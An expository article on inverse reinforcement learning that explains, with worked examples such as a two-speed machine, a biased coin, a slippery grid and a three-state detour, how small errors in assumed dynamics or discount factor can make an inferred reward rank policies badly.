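# How errors in the assumed environment dynamics affect inverse reinforcement learning

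## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes and how an inferred reward is judged

Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores every event in an environment, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a demonstrator's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first formally stated the problem in 2000. Economists study a closely related problem called revealed preference. Biologists have used inverse reinforcement learning to study animals, and engineers use it when people can demonstrate a task more easily than they can write a reward function for it.

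Inverse reinforcement learning is used for imitation learning and for preference elicitation. In imitation learning, an engineer wants a machine to copy the demonstrator, so the inferred reward can misdescribe the demonstrator's aims without doing harm, as long as the copy performs well. In preference elicitation, the goal is to learn the reward itself, in order to understand the demonstrator or act on the demonstrator's behalf. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish these uses and write mainly with preference elicitation in mind, which is where the results on misspecification mostly matter.

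Behaviour alone does not determine a reward function. Someone who carries an umbrella on a dry-looking morning may hate getting wet, or may just think rain is likely. The learner (the inference algorithm) therefore needs a behavioural model, a rule for which behaviour follows from which reward. The model must include how the world responds to actions and how heavily the demonstrator discounts the future. In practice both are estimates, so it matters whether small errors in them lead to only small errors in the inferred reward.

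### A machine with two speeds

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. For example, a workshop machine may be either working or broken. Each hour that it works, the operator runs it slow or fast. Running it slow never breaks it, while running it fast breaks it with probability 1/4. A broken machine takes one hour to repair, whichever action the operator picks. These probabilities make up τ.

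The reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Suppose a slow hour earns 1, a fast hour earns 3.2 unless the machine breaks, in which case it earns 0, and an hour of repair earns 0. Let γ be 0.8, so a reward one hour away counts for 0.8 of the same reward now.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value V in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. Take the policy of always running fast. A fast hour earns 3/4 × 3.2 = 2.4 on average, so the two values satisfy

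V(working) = 2.4 + 0.8 × [3/4 × V(working) + 1/4 × V(broken)]

V(broken) = 0 + 0.8 × V(working)

which gives V(working) = 10 and V(broken) = 8. Equations of this kind, which tie the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it, bear the name of Richard Bellman. Always running slow has a value of only 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the operator runs the machine slow for one hour and then returns to running it fast, Q(working, slow) = 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, compared with Q(working, fast) = 10. No single departure improves on running fast, so running fast is optimal. From here on, Q means the Q-value under an optimal policy unless stated otherwise.

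J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π from the starting distribution, and the policy order is the ranking of all policies by J. The theory assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable.

### Three models of behaviour

In the inverse version of the example, the learner knows the states and actions and sees the operator's policy, but has to recover R. This is an idealisation, since a real learner sees only a finite sample of actions, but it ensures that any remaining error comes from the assumptions and not from a shortage of data.

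Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume one of three behavioural models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The oldest is optimality, in which the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q-value. When several actions tie, a common convention is that the demonstrator chooses among them with equal probability. Under this model, the operator of the workshop machine would always run it fast.

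The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all available actions b, and β is the temperature parameter, though a higher β means less noise. With β = 1 and Q-values of 10 and 9, the operator runs the machine fast about 73% of the time. When the machine is broken, both actions have the same Q-value, so the operator picks each half the time.

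In the maximal causal entropy model the demonstrator does not make mistakes, exactly, but maximises a different objective:

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is, and the weight α sets how much randomness is worth. The solution has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann policy, with a "soft" Q-value in place of the ordinary one:

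Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, S′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(S′, b)/α) ]

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b)/α)

With α = 1 the operator runs the machine fast about 74% of the time. This differs slightly from the Boltzmann figure because the operator can randomise without losing reward when the machine is broken, which makes a breakdown slightly less bad. Skalse and Abate loosely justify the model on the grounds that a person with limited planning ability will tend to avoid strategies that a single mistake would ruin.

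All three models depend on τ and γ because the Q-values do. If R stays the same and the chance of a breakdown rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the Boltzmann-rational operator runs the machine fast about 54% of the time instead of 73%. With the original τ and γ lowered to 0.5, the figure is 76%. A learner that observes 54% but assumes the wrong breakdown rate will attribute the operator's caution to the reward. The models are also inaccurate in other respects. Skalse and Abate cite work that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from these standard assumptions.

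### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even a learner with a perfect model faces ambiguity, because different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. Most of what follows involves three transformations of the reward.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. For the machine, let Φ(working) = 0 and Φ(broken) = 5. A fast hour that ends in a breakdown now earns 0.8 × 5 = 4 instead of 0, and the hour of repair earns −5. The operator's choices do not change, because the 4 gained equals the discounted value of the 5 lost an hour later. The Q-values of running fast and running slow are still 10 and 9, even though someone reading the new rewards alone would conclude that the operator likes breakdowns. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition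 function, provided that the discount factor is the one used in the shaping.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) introduced S′-redistribution, which changes how the reward for an action is spread over its possible outcomes while keeping the average under τ the same. A fast hour earns 3.2 on survival and 0 on breakdown, an average of 2.4. A reward of 0 on survival and 9.6 on breakdown has the same average, because 1/4 × 9.6 = 2.4. S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward of an impossible transition. A slow hour never breaks the machine, so the reward for a breakdown during a slow hour could be a million.

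A study of errors in τ needs rewards that depend on the next state, even though letting the reward depend only on state and action would avoid this second ambiguity. In a single environment, replacing R(s, a, s′) with its average over next states gives an equivalent reward. But that average depends on τ, so the two rewards are generally not equivalent under any other transition function.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant. Doubling the machine's rewards changes the Q-values to 20 and 18, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

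Skalse and Abate proved in the 2023 paper that two reward functions have the same policy order, under a given τ and γ, exactly when some sequence of potential shaping with γ, S′-redistribution with τ and positive scaling turns the first into the second.

The behavioural model determines how much of this ambiguity a learner faces. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, two rewards yield the same policy exactly when they differ by shaping and redistribution. If β or α is known, the policy reveals the scale of the rewards, since doubling them raises the operator's probability of choosing fast from 73% to 88%. Optimal behaviour reveals less, because it identifies the best policies but does not determine most of the ranking below them. For example, a person who always takes tea when offered tea, coffee and juice has shown that tea comes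 first, but not whether they prefer coffee to juice.

For the two noisy models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the learner's model is right in every respect, because every reward that fits the data gives the correct policy order. But shaping cancels only under the γ used to construct it, and redistribution only under the τ used to construct it. With γ = 0.9, the 5 subtracted after a breakdown would be discounted to 4.5, and the bonus of 4 would no longer offset it.

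### Assumed, actual and judging dynamics

Let f be the learner's behavioural model, which turns any reward function into a policy, and let g be the process that produced the behaviour. If the true reward is R, the learner observes the policy π = g(R) and returns some reward R′ with f(R′) = π. The learner's model is misspecified when f and g differ.

Dynamics matter in three places, and they need not be the same in each. The learner assumes a transition function τ1 and a discount factor γ1, which are part of f. The behaviour arose under τ2 and γ2, which are part of g. Someone then evaluates or uses the inferred reward under τ3 and γ3. In the workshop, the learner might take the manufacturer's breakdown rate of 25% as τ1, while the operator has been using a machine that breaks 30% of the time (τ2), and the owner wants to apply the inferred reward to a new model that breaks 10% of the time (τ3).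 Often τ3 equals τ1 or τ2. When it equals neither, the problem is one of transfer, as when a developer learns a reward in a simulator and then uses it on a physical robot.

This notation makes the difference between imitation and preference elicitation precise. Suppose τ1 is wrong and the learner has found R′ with f(R′) = π. Someone who only wants to copy the operator can apply f to R′ and recover the operator's policy π exactly, because the error that τ1 introduced during inference cancels during planning. The error does not cancel for an owner who wants to know what the operator was trying to achieve, or who optimises R′ with a more accurate model of the machine.

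In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that any difference between the transition functions τ1 and τ2, however small, rules out a guarantee better than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same holds for the discount factors γ1 and γ2 wherever actions influence what happens next. How much these results matter depends a good deal on the scale.

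### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The Euclidean distance between two rewards, each written as a vector of its values on all transitions, does not measure how much the preferences they describe differ. Suppose one reward assigns 0.002, 0.001 and 0 to tea, coffee and juice, and another assigns −0.002, −0.001 and 0. The two vectors are less than 0.005 apart but describe opposite preferences. In general, scaling R and −R towards zero brings them arbitrarily close together, while R and 1000 × R describe identical preferences and can be very far apart.

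A better distance between reward functions ignores every difference that does not change how they rank policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for standardised reward comparison, defines a family of such distances. Most of the later theorems use a version that is computed in three steps.

The first step replaces R with c(R), the reward with the smallest Euclidean norm among all those that differ from R only by shaping with γ3 and redistribution with τ3. This reward is unique, so all rewards that differ only in these ways are replaced by the same one. The machine's reward function has eight entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state, and this step leaves only two dimensions. They correspond to the operator's preference between fast and slow when the machine works and when it is broken.

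The second step divides c(R) by its length to remove scale, which gives s(R). If c(R) is zero, because every policy is equally good under R, then s(R) is also zero.

Third, take half the Euclidean distance between the two results:

d(R, R′) = ½ × ‖s(R) − s(R′)‖

Skalse and colleagues also propose a variant of the first step that is easier to follow. It fixes any policy, computes that policy's value function Vπ under R, and replaces each reward with the average over next states of R(s, a, S′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(S′). For the machine, with "always fast" as the fixed policy, this gives 0 for running fast, 1 − 10 + 8 = −1 for running slow, and 0 for both actions during repair. The shaped version, which seemed to favor breakdowns, gives the same four values, although its Vπ(broken) is 3 instead of 8.

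Because a non-trivial s(R) always has length 1, the distance depends only on the angle θ between s(R) and s(R′). Two unit vectors at angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, and d is half of that, so d = sin(θ/2). The drinks example has a single state, so shaping only adds a constant to every reward, and standardising means subtracting the average and dividing the result by its length. The table compares several rewards with a true reward of 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for juice.

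| Inferred reward (tea, coffee, juice) | Angle | Distance | Relation to the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 12, 10 | 0° | 0 | Same order of policies |
| 2, 0, 1 | 60° | 0.50 | Tea still best, coffee and juice swapped |
| 1, 0, 1 | 90° | 0.71 | Orthogonal |
| 0, 2, 1 | 120° | 0.87 | Tea now worst |
| 0, 1, 2 | 180° | 1 | Opposite order of policies |
| 1, 1, 1 | none | 0.50 | Indifference |

A distance of 0.5 thus corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. The sensitivity paper describes 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, which is imprecise by its own formula. The last row perhaps gives the more useful benchmark. A reward function that is indifferent among all policies, and so contains no information about anyone's wishes, is exactly 0.5 from every reward that is not indifferent. A learner therefore has to guarantee a distance below 0.5 to guarantee an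 improvement on this uninformative reward.

Different rewards can be at distance 0 from each other, so d is a pseudometric rather than a metric. This is deliberate, because numerically different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also gives this reason for using pseudometrics.

### What a small distance buys

The main argument for this distance is that it bounds regret, the amount lost by optimising the wrong reward. Let R1 be the true reward and R2 the inferred one, with J1 and J2 their evaluations of policies. For a given τ and γ there is a constant U such that, for any two policies with J2(π2) ≥ J2(π1),

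J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U × (max J1 − min J1) × d(R1, R2)

The condition describes someone who switches from π1 to π2 because π2 does at least as well by the inferred reward. The left side is the resulting loss in true reward. The bracket on the right is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward that any policy could achieve, so the inequality bounds the loss as a fraction of that gap. A second inequality gives a lower bound with a constant L. For any two rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least L × (max J1 − min J1) × d(R1, R2). A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other pseudometric with both properties agrees with this one up to constant factors.

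The constants depend on the environment, and the general theorem does not give their values, so a distance of 0.1 does not mean a loss of 10%. The bound also applies to the worst move, not the typical one. In the second row of the table, the learner has swapped coffee and juice. Whoever fully optimises that reward serves tea every time and loses nothing. But a café that serves tea half the time and coffee the other half earns 1.5 per round by the true reward and 1 by the inferred one. Serving only juice also earns 1 by the inferred reward, so the rule permits the switch, which reduces the true reward by 1.5 out of a possible range of 2. The same distance of 0.5 is therefore compatible with no loss at the optimum and a loss of three quarters of the range before reaching it. Practical algorithms seldom reach the exact optimum, which is a reason to care about the whole policy order, but someone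 confident of full optimisation could fairly call the measure too strict.

Whether a model fails can depend on the distance used to compare rewards. An earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), does not change under shaping or scaling, and it bounds the regret of optimal policies. It does not use τ, which is useful when the dynamics are unknown, but it does change under S′-redistribution. Skalse and Abate note that, starting from any reward, redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. All three standard models give those two rewards the same policy. Under EPIC, all three would therefore fail even with perfectly specified dynamics, so EPIC could not isolate the effect of an error in τ.

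Experiments also give STARC distances some support. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well various distances correlated with the regret of optimal policies. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778, and the STARC distance that used the same norms had 0.856. For a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The estimate for two rewards that differed only by shaping was about 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2, when the true distance was 0, but the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. At present, the distance seems more dependable for proofs than for measurements in large systems.

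### When a learner counts as robust

What remains is to say when a learner with model f can cope with data from g. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all reward functions R1 and R2 under consideration:

1. If f(R1) = g(R2), then d(R1, R2) ≤ ε. Whatever reward the learner infers lies within ε of the true one.
2. If f(R1) = f(R2), then d(R1, R2) ≤ ε. The learner would also come within ε if its model were correct.
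3. Im(g) ⊆ Im(f). Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce from some reward.
4. f ≠ g. The model really is misspecified.

The first condition is the most important. The second excludes cases in which f gives the same behaviour for two very different rewards but g happens never to expose the problem. This condition is demanding for the optimality model, because the tea drinker's behaviour fits both the first and second rankings of coffee and juice, and those rewards are 0.5 apart even when the dynamics are correct. The third ensures that the learner never receives data its model cannot explain. For example, the optimality model allows an operator to run the machine fast 100% of the time, 0% of the time or in an even split, so it cannot explain an operator who does so 73% of the time. What an algorithm does with such data depends on how it was programmed. The fourth condition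 only keeps the terminology sensible.

Because the conditions must hold for all rewards, a single bad pair defeats the guarantee. A failure of ε-robustness shows that some reward function fits the behaviour and lies far from the truth, but not that a given algorithm would choose that reward or that a typical demonstrator would have it. The set of rewards under consideration need not contain every conceivable one. If there is good reason to think that the true reward is simple, or that it depends only on the current state, one can restrict the set accordingly and check ε-robustness again. The guarantee then applies only if the true reward is in the restricted set and the learner chooses only from that set.

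## Slightly wrong transition probabilities: the slippery grid

A learner that assumes the wrong transition function τ may infer the wrong reward. The practical question is how wrong the reward can be when τ is almost right. In 2023 Skalse and Abate settled only the strictest version of this question. They proved that a learner with any error in τ cannot guarantee a reward with exactly the same optimal policies as the true one. The result covers every behavioural model that is invariant to S'-redistribution, meaning that it predicts the same policy from any two rewards that differ only by S'-redistribution under the model's own τ. The same theorem rules out the guarantee for any error in the discount factor, if the model is invariant to potential shaping and actions affect what happens next.

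Exact agreement is a strict test, because a learner that confuses two nearly equal drinks at the top of someone's list fails it just as one that reverses the whole list does. Skalse and Abate pointed this out. They said that if τ1 is close to τ2, the inferred reward would presumably rank policies much as the true reward does, but they left the question to further work.

Skalse and Abate revisited the question in their 2024 sensitivity paper, using the STARC distance instead of requiring exact agreement. Suppose a behavioural model is invariant to S'-redistribution under whichever transition function it uses. They proved that if the learner applies this model with τ1 while the demonstrator follows it with a different transition function τ2, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for any transition function τ3 and discount factor used to judge the result.

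A learner that assumes a wrong τ, even one with a single probability off by a millionth, is not guaranteed to infer a better reward than one that ranks all policies equally. The 2023 expectation was therefore mistaken, at least as a claim about guarantees.

The theorem also applies to far more than the three standard models. Redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected reward, so it doesn't change the optimal Q-values, and Skalse and Abate show in their longer 2024 paper that their exact-agreement result covers every policy computed from those Q-values. A model could avoid the theorem only if its demonstrator cared about how reward is spread over the possible outcomes as well as its average, as a risk-averse person does. None of the three standard models includes risk aversion.

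### A coin that is almost fair

A player may accept or refuse one bet on a coin toss. Refusing earns 0, and nothing after the toss matters. The learner assumes the coin is fair, but it lands heads 51% of the time. Each reward function below is a pair giving the reward for heads, then the reward for tails.

| Reward (heads, tails) | Average with the assumed coin (0.50/0.50) | Average with the actual coin (0.51/0.49) |
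|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| (−49, 50) | 0.5 | −0.49 |

Under the learner's assumptions, both rewards make the bet worth 0.5, so the learner predicts the same behaviour for both. With the actual coin, a player with reward (1, 0) gains by accepting, while a player with reward (−49, 50) loses. Accepting or refusing is the only choice that matters here, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, and their distance under τ2 is 1.

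Suppose the player's true reward is (1, 0) and the player knows the coin. An optimal player always accepts, and the learner can explain this with either reward in the table. A Boltzmann-rational player with β = 1 accepts 62.5% of the time, compared with the 62.2% that the learner would expect from (1, 0), because the bet is actually worth 0.51. The learner therefore looks for rewards that average 0.51 on a fair coin, such as (1.01, 0.01) and (−48.99, 50.01). Under the actual coin, (1.01, 0.01) gets the player's preferences exactly right, while (−48.99, 50.01) reverses them.

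The same trick works for any pair of probabilities. Let p be the assumed probability of heads and q the actual one, and let x and y be the rewards for heads and tails. Write A for the average reward under p and X for the average under q. Then

A = p x + (1 − p) y

X = q x + (1 − q) y

and subtracting the first line from the second gives

(q − p)(x − y) = X − A

The learner can infer A from the player's behaviour. But as long as q differs from p, for any value of X there are rewards x and y that produce both that X and the inferred A. For a given A and X, the smaller the error, the further apart x and y must be. If the probabilities differ by 0.01, moving the average from 0.5 to −0.49 requires rewards that are 0.99/0.01 = 99 apart, such as −49 and 50. If the probabilities differ by 0.001, the rewards must be 990 apart.

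### Firm ground and slippery ground

It made sense to judge the bet by the actual coin, but sometimes the learner's assumed dynamics matter instead, because they may describe a simulator, or a better machine that will later use the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem for this case with a square grid on which an agent can move up, down, left or right. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off the right edge reappears on the left, and every square is like every other.

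The learner assumes that each move goes where the agent intends. In reality the ground is slippery. An agent that tries to move right ends up straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other three moves slip in the same way. Now consider two reward functions that depend only on how the agent has moved:

| Movement | Rightward reward | Diagonal reward |
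|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |

On slippery ground, trying to move right earns an average of (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 under the rightward reward and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the diagonal reward. Trying to move left earns −1 under both. An attempt to move up or down is as likely to slip left as right, so it earns 0 on average under both. A demonstrator therefore behaves the same way with either reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 tries to move right 53% of the time, up and down about 20% each, and left 7%.

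On firm ground, the agent never moves diagonally. Moving right then earns +1 under the rightward reward and −1 under the diagonal reward, while moving left earns −1 and +1 respectively. The two rewards are therefore opposites under τ1, with a distance of 1 between them.

A learner that assumes the ground isn't slippery will conclude from the 53% that the demonstrator likes going right. This is correct if the demonstrator has the rightward reward, but backwards if they have the diagonal reward. A robot with a perfect grip that optimises the inferred reward will then move right forever. For the demonstrator with the diagonal reward, this is the worst possible policy, because it gives a reward of −1 at every step.

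A grid on which two moves in three go astray is a long way from firm ground, so this version of the example says little about small errors. But the example survives when slips are rare. Let δ be the total probability of a slip, half of it to each side. Keep −1 for a step straight to the right, and let z be the reward for a diagonal step to the right, with the mirror image on the left. The diagonal reward matches the rightward reward on slippery ground if

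−(1 − δ) + δ z = 1, so z = 2/δ − 1

| Total slip probability | Reward needed for a diagonal step right | Average for trying to move right |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 | 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1 |
| 10% | 19 | 0.90 × (−1) + 0.10 × 19 = 1 |
| 1% | 199 | 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,999 | 0.999 × (−1) + 0.001 × 1,999 = 1 |

At every slip probability in the table, the diagonal reward and the rightward reward are still opposites on firm ground. Making the learner's assumption more accurate makes the diagonal reward stranger without bringing the two closer together. When 1% of moves slip, the demonstrator must mildly dislike every step that goes as planned and accept it for the chance of a slip, which has a reward of 199.

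### The proof in two parts

The proof generalises both examples. It starts from two transition functions that differ, for example, in the probabilities of what follows action a in state s. Let R† be a reward function that is zero except on the outcomes of that action in that state, where its rewards average 0 under one transition function and 1 under the other. Such rewards exist because these two linear equations could conflict only if one list of probabilities were a multiple of the other, and since both lists sum to 1, they would then be identical. For the coin, R† = (50, −50) averages 0 when the coin is fair and 1 when it lands heads 51% of the time. Subtracting R† from (1, 0) gives (−49, 50), the rewards in the coin example.

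Under the transition function that makes R† average 0, adding any multiple of R† to a reward is an S'-redistribution, so it doesn't affect behaviour. Under the other transition function, R† gives some policies higher returns than others, because every state is reachable and a policy that visits s earns more by taking action a there than by never taking it. R† and −R† therefore rank policies in opposite orders under that transition function, and the distance between them is 1.

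Since τ1 and τ2 differ, the judging function τ3 cannot equal both.

If τ3 differs from τ1, as it did when the actual coin was the yardstick, we can choose R† to average 0 under τ1 and 1 under τ3. The learner's model then predicts the same policy from R† as from −R†, even though the distance between them is 1 by the yardstick. This violates the second condition of ε-robustness for every ε below 1, so the failure in this case is worse than the theorem's figure of 0.5 indicates.

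If τ3 equals τ1, as it did on the grid, then τ3 differs from τ2. Choose R† to average 0 under τ2 and 1 under τ3. Two demonstrators, one with R† and one with −R†, now behave identically but want opposite things by the yardstick. Let R′ be whatever reward the learner infers from their shared behaviour. By the triangle inequality,

d(R′, R†) + d(R′, −R†) ≥ d(R†, −R†) = 1

The two distances on the left cannot both be below 0.5, so the learner's error is at least 0.5 for at least one of these demonstrators.

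The grid can also illustrate failure under the actual dynamics. A learner that assumes firm ground gives diagonal steps zero probability, so it can assign them any reward. One reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour gives +1 for a step straight to the right and −199 for a diagonal step to the right, with the mirror image on the left. With 1% slips, trying to move right then earns 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 on average, the opposite of what the demonstrator's behaviour indicates.

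The theorem applies to every choice of τ3, but the cause of the failure depends on which one is chosen. When τ3 is the actual dynamics, the failure comes from the learner's mistake about the dynamics. A Boltzmann-rational learner with the coin's true bias would recover the player's preferences perfectly. When τ3 is the assumed dynamics, correcting the mistake would not restore the guarantee. Even a learner that modelled the grid's slipperiness exactly could not distinguish the rightward reward from the diagonal one, so it could not tell what the demonstrator would want on firm ground. Observing the same demonstrator on firm ground would resolve the ambiguity. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate use the same grid to make this point about transfer, with a learner that correctly models the slippery ground. For this choice of τ3, the theorem is largely a result about transferring a reward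 between environments.

### One wrong state-action pair

The proof holds even if τ1 and τ2 differ in only one place. To see how much a single error can matter, suppose the learner in the workshop example assumes that running the machine fast breaks it 25% of the time, when the true figure is 26%. The learner is right about everything else.

The operator's true reward for a fast hour is still 3.2 on survival and 0 on a breakdown, and an optimal operator still always runs the machine fast. Now compare a reward of 53.2 for survival and −150 for a breakdown, with everything else unchanged. At the assumed breakdown rate a fast hour is worth

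0.75 × 53.2 − 0.25 × 150 = 2.4

This is exactly what the learner would calculate from the true reward, so the altered reward explains the operator's behaviour equally well. At the actual breakdown rate a fast hour is worth

0.74 × 53.2 − 0.26 × 150 ≈ 0.37

which is less than the 1 that a slow hour earns. An owner who adopts the altered reward and plans with the correct breakdown rate will therefore run the machine slow. By the operator's true reward, the value of a working machine falls from about 9.8 to 5.

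A single error can distort the learned reward however large the environment is. A grid of 100 by 100 squares has 40,000 combinations of square and move. Even if the learner is right about 39,999 of them, it can still add a multiple of R† to the reward for the remaining one. If that multiple is large and positive, the rest of the reward becomes negligible, and policies are ranked almost entirely by how often they make that move on that square, with early visits counting more than late ones. A large negative multiple reverses this ranking. If demonstrators seldom reach the square, the multiple has to be larger to have the same effect.

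When the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities of every state-action pair, it can give each action any average reward under τ2 without changing any average under τ1. So for every possible ranking of policies under τ2, some reward that fits the behaviour produces that ranking.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees and does not predict a typical learner's error. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but they still expect reliable preference elicitation by this method to be very difficult, because nobody will ever have a perfect behavioural model. They recommend examining inferred rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other sources of data. How far their pessimism is justified depends on how often the bad pairs occur, which again depends on the choice of metric.

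The coin player's behaviour fits both (1.01, 0.01) and (−48.99, 50.01), and the damage under the actual dynamics depends on which one the algorithm returns. An algorithm that gives both outcomes of the toss the same reward would return (0.51, 0.51), which represents the player's preferences exactly. It would do equally well with a player whose true reward is (−49, 50). That player usually refuses the bet, and the algorithm would infer (−0.49, −0.49).

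In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate argue that such a rule for choosing among the candidates cannot help much. When the candidates lie far apart, whichever one the rule picks, some other candidate will be at least half the maximum distance away. This is correct, but it shows a failure only for a demonstrator who acts under τ1 and is then judged under τ3, and the coin player acts under τ2. In this example, at least, the theorem depends on not knowing how the algorithm chooses, and a sensible choice removes the error.

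Such a rule doesn't help when the distance between rewards is measured under the assumed dynamics. All the rewards that a Boltzmann-rational learner could return order policies the same way under τ1, so the outcome depends on the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate maintain that assumptions about the true reward would not change their negative results either, because every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but is far away by this measure. On the grid this seems too strong. Someone who is confident that no demonstrator values a slip at 199 can dismiss the diagonal reward when 1% of moves slip, and the learner interprets the rightward demonstrator correctly. The smaller the error in τ, the more extreme the counterpart has to be. This is why limiting the size of the rewards makes it possible to prove error bounds proportional to the error in τ, and why restricting the class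 of rewards can restore a guarantee.

A robustness guarantee can also be probabilistic. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set of plausible rewards with probability 95%, and the learner chooses only from that set. If the learner's model is ε-robust on the set, the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward with probability at least 95%. Skalse and Abate describe this approach and suggest sets of simple or sparse rewards, but leave more specific results to later work.

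Extreme rewards can also be realistic, because people often act for the sake of rare and very important outcomes. Consider a driver who finds a seat belt slightly annoying, with a reward of −1 per trip for wearing it. One trip in 100,000 ends in a crash, which has a reward of −1,000,000 without a belt and, for simplicity, 0 with one. Leaving the belt off therefore gives an average reward of −10 per trip, so the driver wears it. A learner that rounds the chance of a crash down to zero is wrong by only 0.00001, but it can then explain the driver's behavior only by inferring that the driver likes wearing seat belts. If an engineer uses this inferred reward to configure a vehicle for a track where crashes cannot happen, the vehicle will require a belt that the driver would rather take off.

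## A slightly wrong discount factor: the three-state choice

An error in the discount factor causes a problem similar to that caused by an error in the transition function, except that the learner misplaces reward in time instead of among possible outcomes. A theorem in Skalse and Abate's sensitivity paper covers every behavioural model that is invariant to potential shaping under its own discount factor. If the learner applies such a model with γ1 while the demonstrator follows it with a different γ2, the learner's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds however close γ1 and γ2 are, and whatever discount factor γ3 is used to measure the error in the inferred reward.

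The theorem requires that, in at least one state, two actions lead to different distributions over next states. Most interesting environments meet this condition. If an environment does not, as when a customer's choice of drink has no effect on the next day, shaping adds the same average amount to every action in a state, so it cannot favour one action over another under any discount factor.

All three standard models are invariant to shaping. Skalse and Abate expect the same of any model with exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γ^t.

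### A detour and a loan

Skalse and Abate explain the theorem with a three-state environment. From s0 the agent can go straight to s2 or visit s1 on the way, and nothing after s2 matters. Suppose the direct route earns 0.5, while the detour earns 0 on its first step and 1 on its second. The learner assumes γ1 = 0.90, but the demonstrator's discount factor is γ2 = 0.91. The detour is better under either value.

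We can shape this reward using the learner's discount factor of 0.90 and a potential Φ that is 50 at s1 and 0 elsewhere. This adds 0.90 × 50 = 45 to the reward for the first step of the detour and subtracts 50 from the reward for the second.

| Reward | First step | Second step | Detour at γ = 0.90 | Detour at γ = 0.91 | Direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
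| Shaped | 45 | −49 | 45 − 44.10 = 0.90 | 45 − 44.59 = 0.41 | 0.50 |

Shaping works here like a loan. The agent receives 45 and repays 50 one step later, at an interest rate of 11.1%. An agent with a discount factor of 0.90 is indifferent to a loan at exactly this rate. An agent with a discount factor of 0.91 would pay at most 9.9%, so the loan costs it 0.5 in present value, which is enough to make the direct route better.

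An optimal demonstrator with the original reward takes the detour, and the learner can explain this with either reward in the table. Under γ2, the two rewards rank the only two routes in opposite orders, so their distance is 1. Noisy behaviour doesn't remove this ambiguity. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes the detour 60.1% of the time, while the learner would expect 59.9% from the original reward. The learner can account for the difference by raising the last reward from 1 to 1.011, but shaping the adjusted reward in the same way gives another reward that fits the behaviour equally well.

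With a potential of x at s1, the shaped detour is worth γ2 − (γ2 − γ1)x to the demonstrator. It ties with the direct route when x = (γ2 − 0.5)/(γ2 − γ1), and any larger potential reverses the preference. With γ1 still at 0.90, the potential at the tie grows as the error shrinks:

| Actual γ2 | Potential at the tie | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.1 | −8 |
| 0.91 | 41 | 36.9 | −40 |
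| 0.901 | 401 | 360.9 | −400 |
| 0.9001 | 4,001 | 3,600.9 | −4,000 |

If the demonstrator is less patient than the learner assumes, the agent has to give up reward first and get it back later, instead of receiving it first and losing it later. With γ2 = 0.89, any potential below −39 makes the direct route better.

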